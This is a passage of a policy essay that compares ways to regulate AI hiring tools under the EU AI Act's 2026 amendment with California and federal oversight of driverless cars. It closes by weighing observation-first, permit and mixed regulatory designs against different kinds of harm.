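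The delay will also have lasting effects, because a firm that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay exempt for years, while an identical tool launched a few weeks later would have to comply.

The amendment is much stronger evidence against the original start date than against the high-risk duties themselves. It changed when most of the duties begin but left their content largely alone. If the EU had misjudged the dangers of hiring tools, it would probably have dropped them from the high-risk list or rewritten the requirements. The immediate problem was missing standards, and watching employers use the tools for another two years would not have produced those. Supporters of observing first can fairly reply that the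 standards may have been late partly because experts did not yet agree on how to test for things like bias, a problem that early trials could have revealed.

The 2026 amendment also made the Act stricter in one respect. The Commission's proposal had not mentioned sexual deepfakes. Grok's images drew protests from several governments in January 2026, and in March the member states proposed banning AI systems that make sexual deepfakes without consent. The ban was law by July. It covers makers who intend this use and those who could reasonably foresee it but took no adequate precautions. Adding an item to an existing list of bans was probably quicker than passing a new law.

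Another change should produce better evidence by letting firms process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The maker of a hiring tool could now use this power to check for ethnic bias. It would not need the power to check for age bias, because age is not among the EU's special categories of data.

The Act can be corrected, and the 2026 amendment took eight months, compared with three years for the original law. But the amendment rewarded firms that had waited and left applicants without the Act's protection for longer.

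### Driverless cars: permits and crash reports

American driverless cars come under two systems. California requires companies to get permission before using them on public roads. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, does not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA collects crash reports, investigates defects and oversees recalls.

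#### California's permits

California legalised testing self-driving cars in 2012. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued rules for tests with a driver in 2014 and for driverless cars in 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A company needs separate permits to test with a driver, to test without one, and to offer a commercial service. To charge passengers, it also needs permission from a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (2026).

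The DMV knew less than this suggests. The 2018 rules required companies to report crashes and "disengagements" (when the technology failed or a driver had to take over) only for cars they were testing. These duties ended when a company got its commercial permit, just as the cars began to carry the public in large numbers, though the DMV continued to receive crash data. When driverless cars stopped and blocked a street, the DMV found out from social media and the news.

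The DMV also had only one sanction, suspending or revoking a permit. In August 2023 Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV thought removing every car would be too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. Two months later a Cruise car dragged the pedestrian in San Francisco. The DMV then withdrew the company's driverless permits, amid claims that Cruise had paused a video of the crash before the dragging began.

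New rules in April 2026 formally gave the DMV power it had lacked. It can now limit a company's fleet size, hours, locations or road types. Companies must report stranded cars, system failures and miles travelled, but they no longer have to report disengagements. They must also submit a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence on at least 14 subjects, and complete 50,000 miles in each of two test phases before an ordinary car can enter commercial service (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

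The mileage requirement can reveal that a car drives badly every day, but not that it occasionally kills someone. If a company completes 100,000 miles without a death, the true rate could be as high as 3 deaths per 100,000 miles. Human drivers average about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a car 2,500 times as deadly could pass. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025. Even under a permit system, most of the evidence about rare harms comes after the permit is granted.

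The DMV used its new powers against Waymo on 11 November 2026. That week three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another had apparently tried to get around a police patrol slowing traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways until the company shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo could still carry passengers on city streets. Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could only have stopped the whole service or asked for cooperation.

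#### The federal approach

NHTSA's Standing General Order has covered crashes since 2021, but not near misses. For nearly a decade, NHTSA has also invited companies to publish safety assessments. Covington notes that the assessments are voluntary, that NHTSA does not approve or comment on them, and that companies have mostly written general descriptions of their products.

Recalls have had mixed results. In June 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of cars that might drive past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, as CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The problem returned in November. Days after California's order, the company filed two more recalls and was still developing the remedy for closed freeway lanes, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

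Similarly, in November NHTSA began to examine whether a 2025 software recall had stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses that were letting children on or off. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the date Waymo gave for having the new software fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

California had an advantage in November because it could keep the cars off the freeway until Waymo proved that its remedy worked. Waymo responded to the order by stopping freeway rides in every market, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, although the order applied only in California, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. But the DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May, and they did not prevent the November ones.

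The federal approach is now leading to rules. NHTSA plans to define the skills a driverless car must have, with a test for each, before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) links the plan to a series of incidents involving construction zones, school buses and emergency crews. Through years of observation, NHTSA has therefore learned what to test, which a rule written in 2021 might well have missed. But if it meets its deadline, the standards will arrive about seven and a half years after the crash reports began.

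People have suffered relatively little physical harm during the wait. From 2021 to June 2026, companies reported two deaths and 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious. Observation alone does not explain this. Most of the reported crashes happened in California, so NHTSA was largely observing cars that another regulator had already vetted and could stop.

### Rules that produce evidence

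Pony.ai, a smaller driverless car company, shows how the two kinds of regulator can help each other. In October 2021 one of its test cars hit a road divider and a sign in California. The DMV quickly withdrew its permit, which removed the danger. NHTSA then investigated and found that a tiny rounding error had made the software misjudge the car's location and shut down less than 2.5 seconds before the crash. Other developers could then check their own software for the same error.

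Disclosure can also change the conduct it reveals. Guha and colleagues cite evidence that American hedge funds changed their internal governance after they had to disclose more, which made their reports more accurate. Makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration, which publishes the reports and uses them to find risks in products already on sale.

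But a rule can also require the wrong evidence for years. California collected disengagement reports from 2014 and dropped them only in 2026. Companies had some freedom to decide which disengagements to report, and a firm that tested on easy roads would have fewer of them, so a falling count could mean better software or just easier roads. An observation body can change a poor measure faster than a regulator, which usually has to amend a rule.

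### Mixed designs

Governments can combine observation with binding rules in at least four ways:

- Process duties first. Firms must register, report or submit to testing at once, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill proposes, while limits on their products wait for the results.
- Staged permission. A firm starts small and expands as results come in. California's car permits and Utah's prescription contracts both work this way.
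- Tiers. Every firm has light duties, and only the riskiest products need approval. American rules for medical devices follow this pattern.
- A provisional limit. A cap or ban applies from the start, with a sunset clause.

Staged permission is best at limiting harm during the wait, because few people use the product while the regulator knows least about it. It requires a regulator that can refuse the next stage, and it slows down good products along with bad ones. Process duties cost less but leave people exposed to harm. Tiers save effort only if officials can tell in advance which products are dangerous, and a provisional limit works only if lawmakers are willing to let it end.

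The better choice depends on the harm. The case for direct rules is strongest when people already understand both the harm and the remedy. Sexual deepfakes are one example, since it doesn't take a two-year trial to establish that they hurt people. Another is a duty to test hiring tools for age bias, because the harm is familiar and the test is cheap.

The case for observing first is stronger than the case for making rules directly when harm is frequent, measurable and reversible but nobody knows which remedy works. For example, a trial could test whether having a person check every low score would keep good candidates from being rejected.

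The case for requiring permission in advance is stronger when harms are rare and irreversible, because a period without a disaster is weak evidence of safety. But regulators may not know what standard to set. With an adjustable limit like the one Koh and Sanguanmoo propose, they don't have to settle the final standard at the start.

Slow, diffuse harms are the hardest for both approaches to handle. Recruiters may gradually lose the ability to judge an application without software, but a lawmaker could hardly write a sensible rule against that today. To detect this loss, researchers would need to measure recruiters' judgement before the tools spread and again several years later. By then many employers might have nobody left who could do the work by hand, so it would help if some, perhaps public bodies, kept hiring without the software in the meantime.
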